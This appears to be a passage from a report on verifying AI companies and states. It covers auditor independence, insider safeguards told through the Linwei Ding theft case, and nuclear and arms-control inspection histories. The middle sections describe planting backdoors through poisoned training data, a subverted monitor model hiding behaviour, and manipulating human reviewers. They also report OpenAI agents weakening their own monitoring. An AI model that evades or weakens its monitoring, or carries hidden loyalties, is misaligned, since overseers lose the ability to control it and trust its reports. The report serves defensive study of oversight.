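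OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and AISI to try out a way of testing a model without the company seeing the test questions or the evaluator seeing the model. The test runs inside protected areas of NVIDIA processors. The trials involved only small systems outside normal production. If the company owns the servers, the method is also vulnerable because attestation is weak against someone who can open the machine.

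The most serious objection is that auditors may not be independent, because one who displeases a client may not get hired again, even if the contract forbids payment by results. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this matters among polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

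The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. But none of the changes required better instruments or cleverer auditors. The researchers behind the AI Assurance Levels similarly want someone other than the audited company to pay auditors at AAL-3, and they want the leaders of any audit to hold no shares in the company.

METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, so fees cannot have influenced that work, but its critics point to other ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, and strict rules against such ties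 might exclude most of the few people who can competently evaluate leading models.

Gyges's other complaint, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that needs access to the company's systems depends on the company to do its job.

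In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but it can still require redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

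That last right is useful because a reader who cannot see the evidence can at least learn that the reviewer objected to hiding it. The arrangement comes close to AAL-3 in depth of access, but it doesn't include a legal right to stay.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners work for an agency that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove them. In the Volkswagen case, road measurements exposed the cheating, but the company confessed only when regulators threatened to keep its new cars off the market. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and order corrective measures. An embedded evaluator without such powers could still publish a warning or resign publicly, and either would embarrass a company that had advertised the evaluator's presence.

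### When the subject is a state

A government that wants to pass an audit can show auditors a real, well-run data centre that follows every rule while the forbidden work goes on at a site they have never heard of. Everything the auditors report about the first site may be accurate. A firm could try this too, but it would have to hide the second site's electricity, chips and staff from its own government.

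A state can also coerce the people auditors interview. A company can fire an engineer who talks, though the law in some countries protects that engineer, whereas a state can threaten the engineer with prison or threaten their family. Auditors therefore learn very little when every employee confirms the official account. An employee who contradicts it deserves much more attention, although the state may have arranged the contradiction to mislead auditors about where to look.

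The state controls the auditors' movements from the moment they apply for a visa. It can delay them at the border, inspect their equipment, listen to their conversations and supply the interpreter. Even an unannounced inspection, one of the main additions at AAL-4, gives the state warning while the inspectors travel from the airport to the building.

The researchers behind the scale say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion. That inference works less well with a state, because every government has military and intelligence sites that it would close to foreigners whether or not it was breaking an agreement.

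AAL-4 also relies on hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs, but a state that owns the machines can open them or keep events out of the log. The researchers also propose using several audit teams independent of one another, destructive testing of sample chips, and rewards for people who report hidden computing. Each makes deception harder, but the state still decides which buildings the auditors may enter.

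## Safeguards against insiders

On a small infrastructure team, one engineer may run the servers a model works on, maintain the monitor's rules, administer the log, keep the list of approved software for attestation and set up the machines for safety tests. If that engineer turns dishonest, they can silence the monitor, delete log entries, approve altered software and swap the model before a test. The monitor, log, attestation and tests then all fail together, with no sign that they have.

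An insider can disable several safeguards at once because they already have the passwords for their job. An outsider would have to break into each system. Honest error seldom disables several safeguards together, since a mistake in the log doesn't also switch off the monitor.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The government's final count was 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges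 in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. About three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails about a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company.

Google already had many of the usual safeguards. It limited these files to staff whose work involved them, logged transfers out of its network, and compared where people scanned their badges with where they logged in. Its employment agreement barred outside work in the same business. But Ding's job gave him legitimate access to the files, and he didn't tell Google about either company. He also changed the files' format before uploading them, which, according to the indictment, helped him avoid immediate detection.

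Google detected a further upload that Ding made from China on 2 December 2023. When questioned, Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, more than 19 months after he made the first one. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

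The log worked, since Ding evidently hadn't erased it and a search found a year of uploads. But nobody searched that far back until Google learned of the Beijing event. Google looks to have missed an opportunity at the interview in early December, when it had a suspicious upload and a log that went back to 2022 but seems to have relied on a signed statement. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. By the indictment's dates, this was after he signed the statement.

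In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, which require an intent to benefit a foreign government. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

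After an 11-day trial, the jury and Judge Chhabria still disagreed about whether Ding meant to help a state. A security team has to choose its safeguards with much less information. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went unnoticed for 19 months, and a more careful theft might go unnoticed for much longer.

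### Limiting what one person can do

The oldest safeguard is least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires. If one employee in 1,000 would misuse access to a model's weights, and 500 people have it, the chance that at least one would misuse it is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent. With 20 people it is 2 per cent. A company can also grant administrators their powers only for the length of a task, a measure Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include in their third level of security. Neither measure stops someone like Ding, who needed the files he stole for his work.

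Separation of duties prevents one engineer from controlling both a model and the tools used to oversee it. NIST's rule that the people who administer access should not also administer audits can also apply to all four tools, so whoever runs a model should have no control over its monitor, its log, the list of approved software or the conditions of its tests. Two people can still agree to cheat, and a manager above both can order them to do so.

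Compulsory holidays and rotation of duties make such arrangements harder to keep up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend both at level 4, because irregularities tend to surface when the usual operator is away. If an administrator has been closing certain alerts by hand every morning, those alerts will reach a substitute during the administrator's fortnight off.

A two-person rule applies to single actions, such as copying a model's weights or changing the key that protects them. It stops a thief who acts alone and catches some honest mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to enforce the rule technically, for example by dividing a secret so that neither person can act without the other. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

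A rule requiring a second person's approval fails if that person approves without looking or is in on the scheme. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it a harmless favour, and people approve requests as favours too. NIST suggests rotating the duty of approving to reduce the risk of collusion. If one of an engineer's 19 colleagues would approve anything for them, an engineer free to choose the approver can get any request through, while a random draw picks that colleague about one time in 19. The draw should come after the engineer submits the request, because otherwise they can wait for that colleague's turn.

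NIST also warns that waiting for a second person could be dangerous in an emergency. One person should be able to stop an agent that is doing damage, but restarting it can require two.

### Compartments and their effect on daily work

A company can keep a model's weights, which are files, on a few guarded servers. Research ideas are harder to contain because people carry them in their heads. A July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examines how to protect such ideas. Drawing on 20 experts and published cases, it lists 44 ways to steal them. Six of these, including risks from former employees and getting someone to reveal an idea in conversation, were not in RAND's earlier study of weights.

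The experts consistently ranked human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, as the most serious kind of threat. They were thinking of bribery, planted employees, and loyal staff who say too much at a conference or a party. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to pass on in a phone call, so a system that detects large file transfers will miss them.

The study's main safeguard is to divide research into compartments so that each person knows only the parts they need. At level 2 this is an informal habit, and by level 5 the compartments determine where people work and whom they may talk to.

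| Level | Some of the measures it adds for staff | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; security training; exit procedures; protected reporting for whistleblowers | Small |
| 3 | Formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements; screening of new staff; software that flags unusual behaviour; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
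| 4 | Two people for access to the most sensitive ideas; compulsory holidays; limits on foreign travel; reporting of relationships; review of publications | Likely to change how the organisation operates |
| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent; nobody in more than one top compartment; no remote work on protected ideas; possibly living quarters on site | Security comes first even when systems are down |

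If a foreign agency places an employee in the company, a compartment limits what that person can take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that such a person is still hard to detect. Compartments also interfere with research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. The experts disagreed sharply about whether levels 4 and 5 are worth it. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about how much a particular company's ideas are worth protecting.

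Compartments that protect against theft can also obstruct oversight. A safety reviewer who may enter only one compartment can't tell whether a test result in another contradicts the company's public claims. Somebody needs access to both, which level 5 forbids for the top compartments. A company that wants both secrecy and honest review will have to exempt a few people, who then become the ones a spy would most like to recruit.

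### Vetting and continuing checks

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights of the most protected models. At every level, staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The top two levels add interviews with the employee and with referees. Obligations also grow with access. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth must accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job.

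Vetting can keep out someone with a false history or an undisclosed employer, but it is less useful against someone who changes after being hired. Ding's thefts began three years after he joined Google, when a Chinese start-up was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The draft standard would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Ding's main series of uploads lasted less than 12 months, so it could have fallen entirely between two screenings even on the strictest schedule. Rules about second jobs and foreign contacts would have depended on Ding reporting them.

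For this reason the draft also calls for continuous monitoring, which becomes more intensive as access grows. A team from the security, legal and personnel departments reviews the results and can suspend someone's access. Personnel records help because, according to NIST, long-running grievances and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. But most people with grievances never commit a crime, and NIST warns that using these records raises significant privacy concerns.

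Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading state from using insiders. A company can call referees and search lawful records, but it can't consult an intelligence service's files. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from government or new legal powers. These would help against foreign agencies, but would also give a government influence over who may work on the company's most sensitive systems, including those that produce evidence for overseers. A regulator in another country might then trust that evidence less.

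### Sabotage and hidden loyalties

Ding copied files and left the originals unchanged. An insider can also threaten a model's integrity by altering it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest kind of subversion is a political slant. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger activates it. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger and would plan for itself how to pursue the attacker's interests. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of early 2026 could not yet do this but later ones might.

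Sabotage and political slant are fairly easy to find, because ordinary tests measure a model's performance and opinions. A backdoor is harder to find because the testers don't know the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If a company had ten million training documents and a reviewer read 1,000 at random, the chance of drawing any of the 250 would be about 2.5 per cent.

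An employee who prepares training data could add documents that compromise a model during normal work. A second approver helps only if they can recognise what is wrong with the data. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want auditable records of what data a company used and where it came from, so that investigators who find one bad source can trace the models trained on it. They also recommend tighter security around training systems, tests of the model's internals, and monitoring of models in use on the assumption that they may already be compromised. They consider all of these methods underdeveloped and know of no scale for integrity comparable to RAND's five levels for secrecy.

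A company can still use its model after a secret leaks, but if it discovers that the model has been subverted, it has to doubt everything the model has produced. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, a company learns after nine months that its coding model has been planting flaws, and its customers can no longer tell safe code from unsafe. The problem would be worse if the subverted model were a monitor, because a single insider who trained it to ignore a certain kind of behaviour could hide that behaviour across the whole company.

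### The reviewer as a target

Adding human reviewers gives an attacker more people to approach. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) analyses human oversight as if it were a computer system with entry points to defend. It starts from four things a reviewer needs: an understanding of the AI system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job well. An attacker can undermine any of these by manipulating the explanations the reviewer reads, cutting the reviewer's connection to the system, making threats, or getting an accomplice hired as a reviewer.

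In Ditz and colleagues' model, reviewers also take instructions from people with more authority. A manager could tell a reviewer to stop halting a profitable agent, and to outsiders this would look like an ordinary workload decision. Overseers should therefore ask who can give reviewers orders, as well as who can read their screens. Reviewers who can halt important systems need the same vetting and second approvals as people who hold encryption keys. They also need reasonable hours, since Ditz and colleagues warn that poor working conditions can erode attention and motivation even without an attacker.

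Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as an insider, and OpenAI's agents that weakened their own monitoring are a reason to take this seriously. Least privilege and separate administration work for models much as they do for people, and the draft already confines models' experiments to environments with limited privileges. Vetting works less well because a model has no former employers to ask, so evaluations have to take its place. A two-person rule is weaker when both approvers are copies of the same model, since whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other. AI tools can also breach compartments by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to much of a company's code may show users material they have no permission to see.

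### Employees who report wrongdoing

Employees also notice things that monitoring systems don't record. If a manager cancels a safety test because the result might delay a release, there is no log entry, but the engineer who prepared the test knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place protected reporting for whistleblowers at level 2, one level below a formal insider-threat programme, so a company that watches its staff closely but gives them no safe way to complain has skipped a less demanding step.

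An internal reporting channel can expose a dishonest colleague. A complaint about an executive has to reach someone that executive can't overrule, which may mean a regulator. SB 53's protection against retaliation makes reporting safer in California, but an employee who loses a job may still face a long dispute about the reason. The law also can't help employees who don't know enough about the misconduct to report it.

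Several of the measures against spies could discourage honest reports. An engineer in one compartment may see a worrying result and be unable to find out whether the company acted on it. Someone who signs a separate confidentiality agreement for each project may reasonably fear that talking to a regulator would break one of them. Whoever monitors the staff could mistake an engineer who keeps objecting to a release for the disgruntled employee that NIST describes.

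At security level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include the "canary trap", in which a company puts deliberate misinformation into sensitive material so that it can trace a leak. If a whistleblower sends such a document to a regulator, the company could use the false detail to identify the whistleblower and to discredit the whole document. A regulator that receives leaked material from a company with this level of security should check each important fact against another source.

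Companies can reduce these conflicts without giving up the safeguards. They can state explicitly in each confidentiality agreement that it doesn't forbid reports to a regulator. They can have a team outside security review any search of a complainant's records, and deny leak investigators access to internal complaints. At levels 4 and 5, some of what an employee has seen may be too sensitive for an ordinary regulator's office. The company and the regulator can agree in advance on a vetted official who may hear it, so that the employee doesn't have to choose between staying silent and making a report the company would treat as a leak.

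## What inspections of states have shown

A government can imprison anyone who reports it for breaking a treaty, so other governments usually have to check for themselves. Inspectors have visited nuclear plants since the 1960s, and the United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missiles in 1988. These inspections are the best evidence of how well oversight of states works.

### How nuclear safeguards work

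Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. Each declares its nuclear material and plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declaration. The IAEA calls this system safeguards.

Its basis is material accounting, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. For each plant, the inspectors calculate

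material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg, it should have 280 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 277 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. When the material is in sealed fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them and expect no difference. Powders and liquids have to be measured, and there is nearly always a difference because no measurement is exact. A plant that handles 800 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 8 kg even if nobody stole any.

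The IAEA treats 8 kg as a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. An operator might hide a theft in the measurement error. The agency's glossary also lists other ways to conceal one, including borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, replacing fuel with dummies and obstructing inspectors' access.

How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts.

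| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built the factories, tested the process and made the rest of the weapon. This is sensible because a state can prepare for years before it touches any declared material. In practice the agency aimed to check separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about every four weeks and low-enriched uranium once a year, according to its handbook on methods (IAEA, 1985).

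Between visits, seals and cameras maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where controlled items are and what has happened to them. If a seal breaks or a camera's view goes dark, the inspectors have to measure the material again. An intact seal saves them that work, but they settle any doubt by accounting for the material. This fallback matters because Johnston's team defeated seals easily.

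States negotiate with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) over how much it inspects them. In 1982 the safeguards agreements allowed up to about 43,000 person-days of routine inspection a year, and the IAEA and states had agreed on about a quarter of that. The IAEA also acknowledged that it could do the work only with substantial cooperation from the state and the plant operator.

### Iraq's undeclared buildings

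In its 1985 handbook, the agency assumed for planning that any state might divert material, but it also wrote that states which sign up are "genuinely committed to the peaceful use of nuclear energy". The agency had no specific procedure for checking whether a state's first declaration was complete, and its statute did not allow it to search for secret sites.

Iraq ran a nuclear weapons programme in that gap for about a decade. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) explains that much of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad. Inspectors already knew the centre. Former safeguards officials interviewed for *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, a history by the American national laboratory PNNL, recall that every part of the programme began there. However large their samples, the inspectors could measure everything in the declared buildings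 correctly and still learn nothing about the undeclared ones.

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq and to see any document or person. Iraq still tried to hide as much as it could, but unannounced visits forced it to admit to parts of its nuclear programme by that summer. Inspectors also wiped surfaces with cloths and had laboratories test the cloths for particles of nuclear material, which can reveal past work in a room after the equipment has gone.

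The Security Council had allowed 45 days to destroy or remove the programme, but the work took until early 1994. The IAEA started with a team of three professionals. Most of the staff changed at the end of 1993, leaving only the leader, and the newcomers had to relearn what their predecessors had known.

Iraq denied until 1995 that Al Atheer was its weapon design centre, although inspectors had already ordered the site destroyed. In August of that year Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, fled the country. Iraq then handed over large quantities of documents before he could reveal their contents, and gave inspectors access to the people who had done the work instead of to a spokesperson. The inspectors had uncovered the broad extent of the programme themselves, but they got much of the detail only because an insider left.

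Iraq's deception led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. It requires them to declare more of their nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, thinks that with these powers the agency would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha.

For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. That conclusion rests on finding no sign of undeclared work, which is weaker than proof that there is none. The Protocol is also voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it.

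### A clock in North Korea's plutonium

According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but took more than six years. Inspections began in May 1992. Officials recall in PNNL's *DPRK* that inspectors at the main nuclear site found a "chemical laboratory" larger than standard plants for extracting plutonium.

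North Korea had declared that it extracted a few grams of plutonium in March 1990, from damaged fuel rods, and it gave the IAEA samples, as IPPNW (2023), a doctors' organisation opposed to nuclear weapons, recounts. The agency could check the date because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into another element, americium-241. Extraction removes the americium, so the process starts again from zero. After t years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is

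2^(t/14.35) − 1,

where 14.35 years is the time in which half the plutonium-241 decays. If all the plutonium came from March 1990, every sample in July 1992 should have had about 12 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241. The samples had differing amounts, which pointed to several extractions instead of one.

The waste didn't match the plutonium either. Extraction leaves liquid waste whose composition should correspond to that of the plutonium extracted. According to an IAEA statement, the analysis suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. The amount mattered because several kilograms could be enough for a bomb, while a few grams would only be a laboratory experiment.

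Laboratory analysis of samples that North Korea itself supplied had shown that its declaration was false. To find out how much plutonium was missing, the inspectors needed to visit two sites they suspected of holding more waste. North Korea refused in early 1993 and announced that it would leave the NPT.

The inspectors had a second chance to gather evidence at the reactor. By measuring selected fuel rods, they could have worked out how long the fuel had been in use and whether North Korea had replaced any of it. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the rods without letting the inspectors set any aside. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Hans Blix, head of the IAEA, had warned that the opportunity would disappear "within days". The evidence was lost when North Korea finished unloading the rods.

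### Iran and the loss of continuity

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted cameras and other monitors in places that ordinary safeguards don't cover, including the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed the extra equipment in June 2022.

As a result, the agency lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made and cannot restore it, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). If inspectors returned to the workshops, they could count the centrifuges Iran showed them but would have no reliable total to check that count against. The missing total became more important after the war of June 2025 because some centrifuges probably survived it, according to the Arms Control Association's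 *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants until that war, and were in one of them on 11 June. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and on 13 June Israel began bombing nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The agency had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

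When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from past operations, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60 per cent, the stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Bomb makers normally want uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, which is a short technical step from 60 per cent.

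Agency guidelines call for monthly checks on such material (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). As of the agency's latest report, on 13 November 2026, nobody had checked the material for 17 months.

Inspectors could in principle restore their knowledge of the uranium by measuring what is left, though they could not do this for the centrifuges. But if they found only 400 kg of the 441 kg, they would still have to judge whether the missing 41 kg was under rubble or in a hidden store.

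In the November report, the agency also expressed growing concern about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Under a rule Iran stopped applying in 2021, Iran should have given the agency design information as soon as it decided to build the plant. An older version of the rule required only 180 days' notice before nuclear material arrived.

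Satellite images have supplied a little of the missing information. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but it couldn't tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack again. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and said the agency must keep what it learns confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained and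 accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

Iran's fear is reasonable, since the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026 and an accurate declaration can also serve as a list of targets. But danger at the bombed sites does not fully explain why inspectors have visited so few places, because 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped the attacks of June 2025. Three of those 13 are units at the Bushehr power station, which was the only place inspectors had visited that quarter in the agency's June 2026 report, and again in November.

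Whatever Iran's reasons, the agency is missing the same evidence. It told Iran in January 2026 that without declarations and access it could not conclude that the uranium was still in peaceful use, but it has not concluded that Iran diverted any.

### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

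The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug producer. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence doubted this, but some Western scientists found the explanation plausible, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

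The West learned the scale of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, arrived in the United States in 1992 with more details. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme. Scientists who could now visit Sverdlovsk mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

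The main evidence came from defectors, 14 years after the treaty took effect. A treaty can protect or reward defectors, but it can't control when they come forward, and another programme might never have one.

Inspections might not have caught this programme either, because the same fermenters can grow vaccines or weapons, and staff can sterilise them before a visit. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the measures would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. Russia, Britain and the United States had agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, partly over access to military laboratories.

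### Missiles at a factory gate and dismantled bombs

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while the other side's inspectors watched. Inspectors could also arrive at short notice and then name the declared site they wanted to see, and the host country had nine hours to take them there.

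Each side also kept inspectors day and night at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of the canisters that left the factory.

The treaty was unusually easy to check. It banned these missiles completely, so a single one would have proved a violation. The missiles were large, few factories made them, and both sides gave up the same thing. A limit of 100 missiles would have been much harder to check, because an inspector who saw one could not have told whether the total was over the limit.

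The inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and by then neither side had the right to inspect the other. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

According to the Belfer Center, South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and in September the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's declaration was complete, with nothing left out. Most earlier work had concerned correctness, or whether declared items were what the state said they were.

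Inspectors arrived in South Africa in November 1991 and spent months comparing operating records with the nuclear material. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had secretly built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. By then the inspectors had been checking uranium for 16 months without being officially told that it came from bombs. von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *在南非的核查*, count seven devices, the last of them unfinished.

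The agency then added weapons experts to its team. Inspectors used daily records from the closed enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and the result was consistent with the declaration. Years of daily records are hard to fake because they have to agree with the electricity used, the waste produced and the material that remains.

von Baeckmann and colleagues stress how much cooperation this took, including access to closed plants and old records. South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it. The case is therefore good evidence that inspectors can confirm an honest declaration, even a complicated one, and weak evidence that they could expose a false one.

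### After the inspectors report

The cases sort fairly clearly by what failed.

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq until 1991 | The agency could check only what Iraq declared | Scope |
| Soviet biological weapons | The treaty provided for no inspections | Scope |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | It closed two sites and unloaded the reactor | Access, then political response |
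| Iraq, 1998–2003 | Inspectors were absent for four years, and war followed despite their findings | Access, then political response |
| Iran since 2021 | It removed monitors; war and then refusals closed sites | Access and political response |
| INF Treaty after 2001 | The right to inspect had expired | Access |

The table shows no instrument failures, but this may make instruments look better than they are. If a state has fooled inspectors by swapping real fuel for dummies, nobody outside that state knows about it. The known cases still suggest that better sensors alone would have changed little, because the problem was usually that inspectors were not present.

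The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports to its Board, which can refer a country to the Security Council, and governments decide what to do. In March 1994, when North Korea was limiting inspections, the Council's president issued a statement calling on the country to let inspectors finish their work, according to an IAEA document. A deal with the United States later that year froze North Korea's plutonium production. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

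Iraq shows the opposite mistake. By December 1998, the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of bomb material, as the Acronym Institute records. Inspectors left that month, before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. Without new results from the field, people took pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value, Baute writes, and defectors told stories that nobody could check.

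The inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the agency's head told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme but needed more time. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Baute had an interest in defending the inspections, but the American-led search after the war found nothing to contradict their findings. The loss of inspectors had also hurt Iraq, because it could not prove that it no longer had a nuclear programme.

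A critical finding can also reduce access. After the Board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (Arms Control Association, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). After the non-compliance finding and the bombing in June 2025, Iran accused the agency's head of bias (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). If the agency withheld critical findings to avoid this, other countries would have no reason to trust its reassurances. Governments can at least agree on the consequences of a finding in advance, so that inspectors aren't blamed for choosing them.

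### Equipment that neither side trusts

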